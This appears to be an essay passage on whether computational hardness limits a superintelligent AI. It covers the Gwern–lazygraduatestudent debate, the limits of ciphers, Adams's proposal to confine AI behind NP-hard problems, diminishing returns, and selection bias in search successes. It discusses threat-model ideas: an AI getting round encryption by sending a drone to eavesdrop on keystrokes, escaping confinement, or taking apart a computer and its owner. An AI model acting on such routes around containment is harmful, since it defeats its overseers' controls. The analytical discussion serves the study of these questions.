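Lazygraduatestudent, an online commenter who studies complexity theory, told Gwern that some problems are hard in practice for the reasons the theory gives. One example is working out who would win from a random Go position if both sides played perfectly, which even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not manage. An AI could still beat every human at Go, because people can't solve that problem either. But the commenter thinks an AI might also be unable to predict how the world would react to its political moves, so people should not imagine it as omnipotent.

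Gwern answered with a saying attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. An AI might be able to steer a chaotic system that it can't forecast. lazygraduatestudent replied that some problems, such as solving Go, are hard without being unstable. Control helps when an agent can influence the outcome, but it doesn't reveal a cipher key that somebody has already chosen.

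lazygraduatestudent and Gwern also disagreed about how much ciphers matter. lazygraduatestudent imagined two simple devices joined by a wire that can only edit text and encrypt it with RSA. To read the messages, an AI would have to break RSA or get access to a device. Gwern suggested sending a drone to pick up the sound of the keyboard. lazygraduatestudent thought this supported the case for limits, since defenders would know what to protect. RSA looks less safe after the disclosures of December 2026, but the example works just as well with AES and a key shared in advance.

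Adams's proposal to confine AI systems behind hard problems can likewise work only if the AI has no way around the problem and the particular instance is hard. Adams's examples include the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability, which are NP-hard, but NP-hardness guarantees neither condition. Experts can also be wrong about which problems are hard, as the attack on HAWK and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed.

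Still, complexity results are some evidence of whether an AI could solve a problem. A LessWrong author who had claimed that they are almost no evidence later withdrew the strong form of that claim. The number of comparisons needed to sort a list grows slowly enough, reaching about 20 million for a million names, that we can correctly infer that sorting is easy. An NP-hardness proof is a reason to expect large instances to be difficult when the answer must be exact. Aaronson observes that people often run into the hard instances when they ask for the best possible solution.

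No amount of intelligence makes it practical to find a random AES-128 key by trying keys, so any plan that depends on doing so will fail. The same conclusion doesn't apply to designing drugs or writing software, where experience and partial feedback reduce the search. Anyone who argues that an AI can't achieve something because the search space is too large should identify a step that resembles key search and show that the AI can't avoid it.

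### Do diminishing returns set a limit?

A weaker argument, which doesn't depend on worst cases, is that further searching tends to help less and less even when a problem has structure, as the shrinking rating gains of chess engines show. *Summary*, a digest of the case against the singularity hypothesis, cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. It also warns that one component that is slow to improve can become a bottleneck for the whole system.

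*intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* proposes that an AI's intelligence rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective computing. Its chance of success at any one task then follows an S-shaped curve. For example, suppose each doubling also doubles the odds of success, and the AI starts with a chance of one in 1,000. After ten doublings the chance is about 50%, and after 20 it is 99.9%. Each set of ten adds about the same amount, but most of the gain comes around the tenth doubling, so returns on a single task can rise before they fall.

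According to the post, an IQ of 3000, which some people have suggested for future AI, may be out of reach even for a civilisation that used all the energy of its star. A logarithmic law would be so restrictive because, by a rough calculation, fewer than 80 doublings separate the number of operations in a year of Bitcoin mining from the number of bits that a year of the Sun's output could erase at room temperature. But in the example above, 20 doublings were enough to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success.

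Diminishing returns make unlimited growth implausible, but they don't show that the limit is near human ability. Gwern notes that a human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Humans have been to the Moon even though each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before.

### Will every large search space yield?

The successes in chess, protein structure and mathematics prove that size alone doesn't make a search problem hard, since a single counterexample is enough for that. They don't show that a good enough AI can search any large space, or what share of large spaces it could search, because people cite only the cases where somebody succeeded. Suppose 100 important problems have enormous search spaces, but only ten have structure that an AI can use. If people hear only about the solved ones, every example they know will be a success, just as it would be if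 all 100 were solvable.

Some of the selection happened before any AI was involved. Evolution favoured proteins that fold reliably, and people tend to keep playing games that reward skill. Mathematicians mostly ask questions that arise within an existing theory, and Aaronson thinks this strongly favours questions they can answer. Fermat's Last Theorem once looked arbitrary, but mathematicians proved it about a decade after connecting it to the theory of elliptic curves. He contrasts it with the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple rule for turning one whole number into another. The conjecture had almost no visible links to the rest of mathematics, and mathematicians had made little progress on it.

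*10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that some ciphers may resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this matters if the AI could take the computer and its owner apart, atom by atom. Developing that technology might itself require an impossible search. The author replies that people might once have expected the same of designing a modern processor, yet engineers managed it, and calls such successes at least weak evidence that the search would not be impossible. But engineers choose designs whose parts they can understand and test separately. A technology that can't be divided up in this way might be much harder to develop.

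Problem lists fixed in advance, such as the 68 open Erdős problems and the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most, give better evidence because they include the failures too. But both lists contain only questions that mathematicians found worth asking, so the success rates on them can't be applied to ciphers.
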